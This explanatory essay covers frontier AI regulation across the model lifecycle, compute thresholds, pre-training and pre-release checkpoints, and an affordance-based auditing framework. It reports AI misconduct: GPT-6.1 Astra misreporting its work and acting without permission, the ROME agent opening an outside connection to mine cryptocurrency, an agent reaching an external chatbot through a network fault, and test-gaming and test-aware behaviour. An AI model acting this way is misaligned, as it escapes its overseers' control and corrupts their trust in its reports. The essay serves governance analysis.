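# Regulating frontier AI across its lifecycle, beyond the split between training and deployment

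## How a frontier model is made and used, and what "training" and "deployment" mean

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, official guidance and company commitments that govern the most capable general-purpose AI models. These are called frontier models, though each law defines the category differently. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing code or operating a computer. Many of the rules apply when a developer trains a model or when it releases one. Critics of this approach argue that risk depends on what a model can do, what it connects to and who can use it, and that all three can change at any time, including before release.

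### From raw data to a base model

A frontier model is a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Software sets these numbers during training. It runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

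Pre-training is the first large run of this kind and uses general data. The developer collects and cleans text, images and audio, and the network trains on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, this takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but little training as an assistant.

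Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six operations per parameter for each token of training data, where a token is a word or a piece of one. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has roughly one billion parameters and was trained on four trillion tokens, so the rule gives about 2.4 × 10^22 operations. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. A threshold of 10^26 operations would be about four thousand times the estimate for OLMo 2 1B.

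Developers save copies of the parameters during training. Each copy, or checkpoint, is a model that someone could run. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) reports that Ai2 saved checkpoints of the same small model at least every 1,000 training steps and published 267 of them. Developers who publish weights generally publish only the final checkpoint. With *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 set out to release the data, code and checkpoints from every stage, which it calls the "model flow". Those stages include "midtraining", a phase that uses higher-quality data after the main pre-training run, so where pre-training ends depends partly on how developers label the stages.

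### Post-training and testing

Post-training shapes or extends what the base model can do. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and the training process rewards some and penalises others. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check where one exists, as with maths answers or code. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

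The stages of post-training have no fixed order. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of six open base models, lists the published checkpoints for several of them. OLMo 2 7B went through supervised fine-tuning, then a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 8B went through reinforcement learning earlier and finished with a separate alignment stage. Ai2 ran three lines of post-training from a single OLMo 3 base model. One was aimed at explicit reasoning, one was aimed at conversation, and one applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. One pre-training run can therefore lead to several models with different abilities, so a rule about "the model" has to specify which of them it covers.

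An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means the parameters stop changing, so testers examine the same model that customers will later use.

Practice is looser than that. OpenAI gave outside testers snapshots of GPT-4o from different stages of training and safety work, starting in early March 2024, before the model's launch on 13 May. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collects testing dates from company documents and warns that the checkpoints testers receive may differ meaningfully from the released model. Testing also happens more than once. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR,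 an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the timing of evaluations as an element that company policies share, with examples during training, before deployment and after it.

### From model to system, and from staff to the public

People usually use a model as part of an AI system, which also includes prompts, databases, tools and other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 2* describes two common additions to a model. A system prompt is a set of instructions from the developer that the software adds to every request without showing the user. Filters, often small AI models themselves, block requests or answers that look harmful.

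Scaffolding is software that lets a model call tools, run in loops or work with other models. It turns a model that produces text into an agent that can search the web, write and run a program, look at the result and try again. It also widens the system's affordances, meaning its resources and opportunities for affecting the world. A developer can add scaffolding in an afternoon without changing the model's parameters.

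Running a trained model is called inference, and the computing it uses is called inference compute. Using more of it can improve the model's answers. For example, a reasoning system writes out intermediate steps before it replies, which lets it work longer on a hard problem. As recently as February 2025, LawAI's *Simplified AI Compute Lifecycle*, a diagram from a legal research institute, attributed about 99% of development compute to pre-training and about 1% to later enhancement such as fine-tuning. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that gains in capability were coming increasingly from post-training and inference compute, and less from model size alone.

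Developers often use a model internally first. Internal deployment is the use of a model or system only within the organisation that developed it, and it may go on for some time before any outsider sees the model. The developer may then release the model to selected testers or customers, and later make it generally available. On general release, the developer usually keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access through a website or a programming interface. Some developers instead let anyone download the weights, and they cannot recall the copies afterwards.

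The model, or at least the system around it, keeps changing after release. Developers study how people use it, fine-tune new versions, connect new databases and add tools. They eventually retire a hosted model by no longer serving it to customers, though they may well keep the weights. They can't retire a model with published weights in the same way.

These steps overlap and repeat, and different companies may carry out different ones. The Centre for Future Generations notes that researchers have divided the lifecycle into as many as nineteen steps. Its own simplest version has three: design, development and deployment.

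### What the two words bundle together

Most discussions divide a model's lifecycle into two phases. The developer first trains the model and, once satisfied with the results, deploys it to do something useful. This division combines at least three separate properties: whether the parameters are changing, whether mistakes matter, and what inputs the model receives. The table shows the usual pattern and includes testing as a separate phase.

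| Property | Typical training | Separate testing | Typical deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the parameters changing? | Yes | No | No |
| Do mistakes matter? | Little: the developer expects them | Little: testers are looking for them | Yes: people rely on the results |
| What inputs does the model meet? | Data and tasks that the developer picked | Cases that testers picked to differ from training | Whatever users and the outside world supply |

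For a good many models the pattern holds well enough. But nothing forces the properties to travel together.

Companies normally keep a model's parameters fixed while customers use it and change them only in a new version. The Go program KataGo is an exception, since its developers keep training it while people play with it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that adjusts its parameters whenever a user accepts or rejects a suggestion. After six months, its parameters would differ from those that testers examined. This is called continual learning, and it differs from the "memory" of current chatbots, which look up stored text without changing their parameters. In January 2026, the Initiative judged that frontier models did not yet have continual learning at scale. Parameters also change unevenly during ordinary training, because developers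 commonly make the adjustments smaller as a run nears its end.

Mistakes in training tend to do little harm, either because the developer has sandboxed the model (run it in a closed-off computing environment) or because the developer isn't using its outputs for anything important. Either condition can fail without the other. A robot that learns by trial and error can break an expensive arm even if nobody relies on its work. Staff can use a half-finished model for serious work inside the company while its training continues, and the temptation grows with the length of the training run.

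The developer's choice of tasks does not determine which inputs a model will encounter. An agent that gets better at a game or an errand reaches situations that its earlier versions never reached. A more capable system may also produce plans that a weaker one would not, and this can happen in the middle of training, before any customer uses the system.

Some advocates of safety testing respond by calling for sharper lines, with a distinct test phase between training and deployment. In that phase, the model would be sandboxed with its parameters fixed, its failures would be harmless, and the test cases would be deliberately unlike the training data. The advocates add that people in governance will need to help keep training and testing properly closed off. Sceptics like the aim but doubt how far it can be achieved. They say there may be a limit to how powerful a system a sandbox can hold,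 and that companies will be reluctant to give up training on the real web because it is so useful. The advocates propose using a stored copy of real web pages on an isolated network instead, with simulated services so that buttons and forms still respond. Whether a copy is good enough is a practical question that arises with training on live websites.

### A model that trains on live websites

In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to carry out errands on the web, such as finding a product that meets several conditions. They started with an existing four-billion-parameter model that reads both images and text, and fine-tuned it on 412 recorded demonstrations from 70 websites. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on about 2,200 tasks on real sites. At each step, the model receives a screenshot and a short report of what its last action did, writes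 out its reasoning, and chooses among 13 browser actions, such as clicking, typing or opening a tab. When the attempt ends, a second AI model judges whether it succeeded.

The training software compares several attempts at the same task. If R_i is the reward for attempt i, the score for that attempt is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose one attempt in four earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The software adjusts the parameters to make the choices in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failures less likely. The updated model is then run on the web for another round of attempts. The team collected about 54,000 attempts across training. Average success on three sets of live-web tasks was 39.3%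 for the original model, 52.0% after the demonstrations and 68.4% after the practice on live sites. Using more inference compute to make four tries at each task raised success further, with at least one try succeeding over 90% of the time, without any change to the parameters.

This is plainly training by the first property, since the parameters change after every round. But the inputs look like those of deployment, as they included pop-ups, redirects, pages that changed while the model was using them, and sites that blocked automated visitors. Yang and colleagues attributed 51% of a sample of 100 failures by the finished model to trouble with access or the environment.

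Mistakes are harder to assign to either training or deployment. Each browser ran in an isolated sandbox, so a crash or stale cookie in one attempt didn't spoil another, but the agent's clicks still reached other people's servers. In *DynaWeb*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent training on the live web may make unintended purchases, alter accounts or submit data, with no way to undo it. They instead use a second model to predict the page that would appear after each action, so the agent practises on predicted pages and makes no real purchases. They report that combining this practice with recordings of real expert sessions improved open web agents on two standard tests.

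A model with web access can affect the outside world while it is still being trained. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave a question-answering model live web access both in training and in use. They allowed it only to send search queries and follow existing links, and considered the risk very low. They warned that a model able to use web forms might happen to edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and that reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this behaviour. They concluded that the burden of proof for giving models web access should rise with capability, "even at train time". In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of an extensive review of their internet use "during training and evaluation" (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says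 its models engaged with US government websites*). The company said it had found no evidence of a compromise at the Securities and Exchange Commission, one of the agencies involved.

A rule that begins at deployment may miss a run like this one, depending on how it defines deployment, while one that begins with training would cover it but might also cover a run that never leaves a closed laboratory network. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *ai lifecycle stages*, which sorts governance documents by the stages they address, finds that current approaches tend to favour controls late in the lifecycle over early intervention. This finding doesn't settle when a developer's duties should begin, or which facts should trigger them: the computing the developer has used, what the model can do, what the system connects to, who can use it, or what kind of company the developer is.

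## The case for checkpoints before training and before release

The simplest approach is to attach a developer's duties to two decisions it has to make anyway: whether to start a large training run and whether to release the result. A checkpoint here means a point at which someone must judge whether the work may continue, not a saved copy of a model.

### Why these two points

Models acquire their capabilities in training, so a model that never learned to break into computers can't do so for a criminal, however badly the developer guards it. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) write in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that "the first line of defence" is to avoid training models dangerous enough to cause extreme harm.

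Release then exposes the public to the model, which Shevlane and colleagues describe as "a large increase in the model's exposure to the external world". In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) estimated that creating the most advanced models of the time cost tens of millions of dollars, while running a finished model was vastly cheaper. Far more people could therefore afford to misuse such a model than to build one. A release can also be permanent. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

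Training runs and public releases are both fairly easy for a regulator to find, and each has a responsible party. Only a few companies can pay for a frontier training run, and a public release is visible to everyone. Users are much harder to regulate. Anderljung and colleagues argue that rules for known users in sensitive sectors, such as law enforcement, would miss part of the danger, because a general-purpose model also reaches people nobody could predict, including criminals and hostile governments. A government can also delay or limit a release, which it can no longer do once anyone can download the weights. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model, with customer-by-customer approval, over security concerns, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026).

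Product law already works this way. Drug companies may sell a medicine only after proper testing, and safety rules for food, cars and airliners also rely on assessing new products. Lawmakers can state the duty in general terms and let technical standards fill in the details, as the EU has done for product safety since the 1980s. Rules about market entry are also harder to escape by moving abroad, because a company that moves its data centre to a country with weaker rules will still want to sell to customers in the country it left. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggest applying rules to the models that people in a jurisdiction can use, wherever the developer trained them.

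The comparison with medicines supports a checkpoint before release better than one before training, because drug approval controls whether a medicine can be sold. To support a checkpoint before training, Anderljung and colleagues cite activities that are dangerous before anything goes on sale. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate and must fly under special restrictions. Most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, undergo security assessments and accept inspections, even if they never sell anything.

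The training checkpoint has a practical advantage too: the developer knows the planned compute before the run starts. Suppose a company plans a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

A company planning a training run can tell in advance whether the run will cross a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but it can't test the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. Anderljung and colleagues offered 10^26 as an example rather than a firm recommendation. They liked that it was simple and objective, and that it would mostly apply to companies that could afford to comply.

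They also saw weaknesses in a fixed compute threshold. Better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, so the threshold lets through more dangerous models over time. Researchers now dispute how well compute tracks capability. Someone could also take an openly published model from just below the threshold and train it further, past the threshold. As one possible remedy, they suggested minimal requirements for publishing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute.

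### What the 2023 proposals would require

Three papers from 2023 worked out what a developer would have to do, and all of them went beyond two yes-or-no decisions. In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander and colleagues (2023) proposed audits at three levels. A governance audit examines the developer's processes. A model audit tests the model after pre-training and before release, and is the only one of the three that resembles a single gate. An application audit tests a product built on the model. They argue that the audits give effective assurance only when auditors coordinate them.

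The other two papers follow the model from planning to use.

| Stage | Shevlane and colleagues | Anderljung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Test earlier and smaller models, forecast what the new one will do, and assess the risk of training it | Assess the risk, predict capabilities from small versions, avoid large jumps in capability, and secure the model against theft |
| During training | Test for extreme risks at regular intervals, and pause if the results are bad enough | Test for dangerous capabilities, possibly on copies saved partway through |
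| Before release | Assess whether release is safe and which safeguards it needs, possibly with a minimum testing period | Test dangerous capabilities and controllability, bring in outside experts, and match the terms of release to the risk |
| After release | Widen access gradually, keep monitoring, and test risky updates before launch | Repeat a lighter assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before large updates |
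| Use inside the developer | Possibly test highly capable models before staff use them | Possibly require a licence for development as well as release |

Shevlane and colleagues also suggested that, after a bad result in training, the developer could investigate the cause, change the data or methods, or train a smaller model. They advised companies to line up other useful work for the idle chips, and to avoid promising customers or investors firm release dates. The advice about release dates is sensible, because a company that has promised a launch date has a reason to pass the model in time to meet it. They added that, in a mature system, a risky run could need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator.

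Anderljung and colleagues sketched four levels of risk to guide release. A model with no severe risk would face no extra restrictions. If the assessment left notable uncertainty, the developer would limit who could receive the weights and monitor the model closely for a period such as 12 months. If a model had some severe risks but also safe uses, the developer might check customers' identities, restrict fine-tuning or prohibit certain applications. Their example is an assistant that can help create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them. At the highest level, the developer can't reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, so it would withhold the model, protect it from theft and consider deleting it.

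The same paper discusses government licences, which it reserves for the highest-risk activities and describes as potentially excessive for the models of 2023. It first discusses a licence for wide release, then explains why that alone might not be enough. Thieves can steal a model before release. Staff and paid testers often use models early, "blurring the distinction between development and deployment in practice". A company may also never release a model, and instead use it to create intellectual property that it sells in some other form.

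The critics' complaint that this approach ignores everything between training and release is therefore unfair to the people who developed it. Critics have a stronger case that the proposed duties are too weak. Both papers make testing before release a core safeguard, but they present their proposals for internal use as things that developers or governments "could" do. A legislature that adopted only the firm proposals would get something close to the binary version.

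Specialists broadly supported both checkpoints at the time. In a survey of 51 experts that Anderljung and colleagues cite, 98% agreed at least somewhat that leading AI companies should assess risks before deployment, and 94% said the same about assessing them before training. The sample was small, and the questions were about what companies should do, not what the law should require.

A checkpoint is also limited by the quality of its tests. Shevlane and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could significantly improve its performance on some tasks. Tests before release would not have measured that ability unless the testers already knew the technique. Shevlane and colleagues also warn that a model able to recognise a test could deliberately behave well during it. Both problems are reasons to keep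 testing after release, as both papers recommend.

### Stopping during training

OpenAI's own rules include a version of both checkpoints. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model.

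In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, as it describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI said it did this because its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and because early evidence suggested that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

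There was another stop the following month, after an agent in training used a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards, the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated.

These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can interrupt training when it chooses to. They are weaker evidence for a checkpoint only at the start of a run, because in both cases OpenAI reacted to something it learned after training had begun. The company now favours more frequent checks. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce a structured document on safety before they carry on with any frontier run of reinforcement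 learning. Ideally, the document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI aspires to the standard of those industries but admits that it will be hard to match for AI.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to bring to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the company's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools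 and services even when that might be unsafe.

*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described OpenAI's decision as a delay, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company had confirmed it would not release the model.

This is about the best example there is in favour of a checkpoint before release. The launch was days or weeks away, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to go ahead, since the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. The tests found a problem in how the model tended to behave, which no one could have identified from planned compute. The problem may also have been hard to separate from the improvement. Beaumont reported that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers never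 received the model, so OpenAI did not have to recall it.

But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. A company with a weaker standard, or a greater need for revenue, could have released a similar model. The outside scrutiny that all three 2023 papers recommend is meant to reduce this dependence on the developer's judgement. The decision also applied to only one version of the model. OpenAI said it would concentrate on making future models safer, and it expects them to be even more capable.

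Above all, GPT-6.1 Astra already existed, and cancelling a launch does not delete a model's weights, protect them from theft or by itself stop employees from using the model. The faults that Jain described, acting without permission and misreporting what it had done, could cause trouble for an engineer at OpenAI as easily as for a customer. In its account of the path to Astra, OpenAI accepts that the risk of unauthorised actions applies to internal development as well as to external deployment.

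OpenAI's current procedure includes a stage between the two checkpoints. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a company document from November 2026, separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model in internal deployment runs outside the research sandbox and can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure before the final review for public release.

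## Regulating what a system is connected to and able to affect

When OpenAI moves a model from its research sandbox into internal deployment, it changes what the model is connected to. The parameters may stay the same, and the public still has no access, so rules that apply only at the start of training and at public release would not cover the change.

In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, published in November 2023 by the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues propose regulating such changes directly. They argue that the distinction between training and deployment matters for risk only because it is a rough guide to a system's affordances. A released system usually has more affordances than one in training, because more people use it and connect it to more things. Where this doesn't hold, they want oversight to depend on the affordances.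 They keep the distinction but treat release as one of several ways to expand what a system can affect.

They focus on catastrophic risk and deliberately prioritize safety over cost, political viability and technical barriers. They use "auditing" broadly, to include risk assessments and evaluations as well as compliance checks. They leave open who should do the auditing, but want both the developer's own auditors and outside ones to have the power to audit at every stage.

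### What a system does, tends to do and could do

Sharkey and colleagues apply the framework to AI systems as well as models, because prompts and retrieval databases can change what a system can do without changing the model's weights. A retrieval database is a store of documents that the software searches to find information for the model.

A system's behaviours are the things it actually does, together with the context in which it does them. Its propensities are its tendencies to do one thing over another. GPT-3.5, for example, could write abusive text, as users showed when they tricked it into doing so, but it usually refused. Its capabilities are the behaviours it could produce, and the paper distinguishes three sets of them:

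- **Contextual capabilities** are what the system could do right now, with the affordances it has. A system without internet access can't browse the web, however good it would be at browsing.
- **Reachable capabilities** also include what it could do with affordances that it could obtain from its present position. GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers on its own, but with web access it could find an online calculator.
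- **Absolute capabilities** are what it could do with any affordances at all, whether or not it could ever obtain them. A chatbot saved on a disconnected disk still has the absolute capability to chat.

The paper defines these sets in words and diagrams. They can also be restated in mathematical notation, which the paper does not use. Let *a* stand for a collection of affordances, and let B(*a*) be the set of behaviours that are possible for the system with that collection. Let *now* be the affordances it has at present, and let O be all the collections it could obtain from there, including *now* itself. Then:

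contextual capabilities = B(*now*)

reachable capabilities = the union of B(*a*) over every *a* in O

absolute capabilities = the union of B(*a*) over every possible *a*

A union contains everything that belongs to at least one of its sets. Since O includes *now*, all contextual capabilities are among the reachable ones. Every collection in O is a possible one, so all reachable capabilities are among the absolute ones.

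If a developer gives the system a new tool, its contextual capabilities grow, and its reachable ones usually do too. Its absolute capabilities do not change, because they already include what it could do with every possible tool. By contrast, training on a fixed set of text changes B itself, so absolute capabilities may rise a great deal, even though the system can only predict the next piece of data during this training.

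What O contains also depends on how capable the system is. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only link to the world is a terminal through which it talks to researchers. If it were persuasive enough, it might convince them to give it internet access. Before they did, its set of contextual capabilities would be small but its set of reachable capabilities would be large, while a weaker system at the same terminal would have small sets of both.

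### From effects back to causes

The framework is "causal" because it starts with the effects a system has on the world and works backwards. The effects come from the system's behaviours, which depend on its affordances, absolute capabilities and propensities. Its capabilities and propensities depend on its mechanistic structure, meaning the algorithms the network has learned. Learning produces that structure from training data and "effective compute", which is compute multiplied by how efficiently the training methods use it.

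Human decisions come earlier in this chain, when the developer designs the training, plans the deployment and sets the level of security. Laws, institutions and commercial incentives influence all of those decisions. The paper proposes five kinds of audit, which examine different parts of the chain.

| Audit | What the auditor examines | An example of what it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| AI system evaluation | What the system can do and tends to do, during and after training | An enforceable plan for what follows a bad result, such as a pause in training |
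| Training design audit | Data, algorithms, compute and the affordances available in training | A regulator's approval before experiments with highly capable systems or large affordances |
| Deployment audit | Who will get access, when, and to what | A new audit before each stage of a gradual release |
| Security audit | Whether the system could gain affordances that nobody meant to give it | Tracking and securing every copy of a highly capable model |
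| Governance audit | Whether the developer's structure and incentives support safety | A record of how the developer made its decisions |

The paper's main rule is that any decision to expand a system's affordances should undergo an audit, including a risk assessment, scenario planning and evaluations. The rule applies at any stage of development. Releasing a model publicly and connecting a half-trained model to the internet both expand affordances, so both would require an audit.

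Sharkey and colleagues similarly propose that the amount of auditing should depend on how much a round of training is likely to add to a system's capabilities. The number of parameter updates is a poor guide to this. They cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved a language model's performance using only 0.1% to 1% of the compute spent on pre-training.

These proposals are stricter than most checkpoint proposals from the same year. Developers would have to register certain experiments in advance and get approval for them, and an institution accountable to the public would have the final say.

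### Four things that determine affordances

Distribution is the number of people who interact with a system and how far others have built it into their own software and organisations. Of the four, it is the closest to what people usually mean by deployment. It can also grow without the developer intending it, if someone leaks or steals the weights or if a very capable system copies itself to other computers. Sharkey and colleagues worry most about sudden increases in distribution. For example, publishing the weights of a system that can explain how to build a biological weapon would give many people access to that ability at once. They want systems released in stages, with trusted evaluators getting access first, and they would forbid publishing weights unless the developer can show that the risks are small enough.

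Tools and scaffolding determine whether a system's output is shown as text on a screen, sent as an instruction to a robot arm, run as a program, or passed to another model. In 2023, systems were too unreliable to make full use of scaffolding. The paper predicted that slightly better systems might manage it, and that their contextual and reachable capabilities could then grow enormously.

In offline training, the developer collects the data beforehand, and the system's outputs affect almost nothing. In online training, some of the data come from the system's own actions, so the system needs an environment to act in. Yang and colleagues, for example, trained a web agent on live sites. Sharkey and colleagues say that online training resembles deployment when the environment is the real world, and they want auditors to review the decision to train online.

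Guardrails reduce a system's affordances. For example, the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion tried to filter out explicit pictures, with only partial success. Software can require an agent to get a person's permission before going online, spending money, running code or starting new copies of itself. Loosening a guardrail therefore counts as a change in affordances, even though the developer has added nothing to the system.

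### One coding agent in six settings

Suppose a company develops an agent that finds and fixes software bugs. The table lists six settings, ordered roughly by affordances rather than by when they would occur.

| Setting | Affordances | What the agent can do now | What it might reach from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold storage | None | Nothing | Nothing, unless a person loads the file |
| Offline training | Its predictions go to the training software | Predict the next piece of code | Very little more |
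| Sandbox without a network | Commands, files and tests on an isolated machine | Edit and run code there | Tampering with the tests, or an escape through a flaw in the sandbox |
| Company cluster with write access | Real code, other running jobs, perhaps passwords and the internet | Change software that the company relies on | More computing power, new accounts, or control over its own monitoring |
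| Public interface | Many users, and the tools that they and the company connect | Work for strangers, subject to filters | Whatever users can be persuaded to connect |
| Open weights | Anything that anyone chooses to build around it | Work for anyone, with no filters that the developer can enforce | Potentially all of its absolute capabilities |

The stored copy's absolute capabilities stay the same when the company loads it into any of the last four settings. Theft matters so much in the framework because someone who copies an idle file can supply the affordances later. Publishing the weights also lets other people train the agent and give it capabilities it never had, which the table cannot show.

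*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes a real version of the sandbox. The training set had about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks agents to fix real software bugs. The agent typed commands in an isolated container with no network connection, and its reward depended on whether the code then passed the tests. The account warns that an agent with a free choice of commands will try dangerous ones. It recommends filtering commands, partly to stop the agent from earning reward by sabotaging the tests. Isolation limits where the agent can do damage, but it may not prevent the agent from learning to do damage.

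The affordance rule and a two-checkpoint rule differ most when the agent moves from the sandbox to the company cluster. The company has started no new training run and released nothing to the public, so neither checkpoint applies. Under the affordance rule, the company would need a training design audit if the agent was still learning, or a deployment audit if employees were about to use it. The rules also differ after release. If the company gives the public version access to email a year later, that expands its affordances again, whether or not anyone regards the change as a new release.

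### More access in training than in a limited release

The company might offer its agent to 20 outside testers through a chat window, with no tools, a filter on its answers and a log of every conversation. Meanwhile, it might train a newer version on the cluster, with write access and an internet connection. The first version could affect the testers by misleading them, but the version in training can change files, start programs and contact other computers without anyone reading its output first. If a rule required an audit only for the limited release, the version with much more access would go unaudited.

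An agent in training can have more access than anyone intended. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how this happened with a coding agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the developers first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a wrong setting or an outside attacker. But the alerts kept returning, and their times matched moments in reinforcement learning when the agent was using tools and running code. Without being told to, the agent had opened a remote-access connection to an outside machine and used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

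In the framework's terms, the developers misjudged the affordances the agent already had. They believed it was confined to a sandbox, but it could make outgoing connections, and it used one to create a further affordance for itself. An auditor who read only the training plan would probably have approved the run. A security audit that tested the network restrictions would have been more likely to find the problem, which is a good reason to have both kinds of audit.

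One incident is weak evidence of how common such access is, but *The Missing Half* (2026), a study of safety risks during training, gives some reason to think it is not unusual. Developers may deliberately relax restrictions when a training task requires tools, and several open-source programs for training coding agents include no sandbox. The study adds that the risks it examines usually require particular conditions and may not appear in every training set-up.

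### The difficulty of ruling a capability out

Under the framework, auditors should consider both capabilities and affordances, but absolute capabilities are very hard to measure. As Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge, a test can show that a system is able to do something but can't conclusively show that it is unable to. Absolute capabilities cover every possible set of affordances, and testers can try only a few. If the coding agent fails 50 hacking tasks, it might still succeed with a better prompt, a tool the testers didn't supply, or many more attempts.

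Testers can narrow this uncertainty by fine-tuning a copy of the system to perform the dangerous task, which gives an approximate upper limit on what someone could achieve by prompting alone. In 2023, Sharkey and colleagues hoped that interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, would help in the longer term. If researchers could establish that a network contained no knowledge of dangerous pathogens, they could predict that it could not explain how to make a biological weapon. Sharkey and colleagues judged the field to be in its infancy, and warned against overstating what tests of behaviour can guarantee. They expected propensities to be harder still to assess, because an auditor would need to know how the system behaves across a representative range of situations.

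Testing a system can expand its affordances. To find out whether an agent can copy itself to another server, testers must give it a way to try. The paper compares this to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. For systems considerably larger than those of 2023, it recommends risk assessments before testing, certified testers and limits on who receives the results.

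Affordances are much easier to list. An engineer can write down which tools an agent has, which accounts it can use and which computers it can contact, and another engineer can check the list. This is the framework's main practical strength. The list may be wrong, as it effectively was for ROME, but an auditor can find such an error without predicting what a neural network will do.

### Where the system ends and its surroundings begin

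Sharkey and colleagues describe absolute capabilities and affordances as "orthogonal", meaning that either can change without the other. To apply this distinction, an auditor must know what belongs to the system and what belongs to its surroundings. They treat prompts and retrieval databases as parts of the system, so changing them changes its capabilities. They treat a scaffolding program as a source of affordances, but they still count the prompts it uses towards capabilities.

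If a developer puts a manual for a hacking tool in an agent's system prompt, the agent's absolute capabilities increase. If the manual is instead on a web page that the agent can open, only its contextual or reachable capabilities increase. In both cases, the agent can do the same things once it has read the manual.

This makes little difference to the main rule, because the paper also recommends renewed auditing when prompts or databases change. But it would matter in a law that applied duties only to new tools or only to changes in capability. In the first case, a developer could avoid the duties by putting the same material in a prompt. In the second, the developer could put the material in an outside source and call it a new connection.

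Capabilities and affordances may rise together in the most capable systems, because thieves are more likely to target these systems and the systems are more likely to be able to copy themselves elsewhere. Sharkey and colleagues accept this possibility, which somewhat weakens the idea that a developer could safely build a very capable system and keep its affordances low.

A related problem is that, under the original meaning of "affordance", one can't list a system's affordances without knowing something about its abilities. The psychologist James Gibson developed the theory of affordances in 1979, and *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) uses it to describe what a technology makes possible for a particular actor in a particular setting. A command line, for example, is useful only to a model that can write commands. Sharkey and colleagues use the word more narrowly,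 for resources in the environment. Their definition makes affordances easier to audit, but an auditor still has to judge which of them a given system could exploit.

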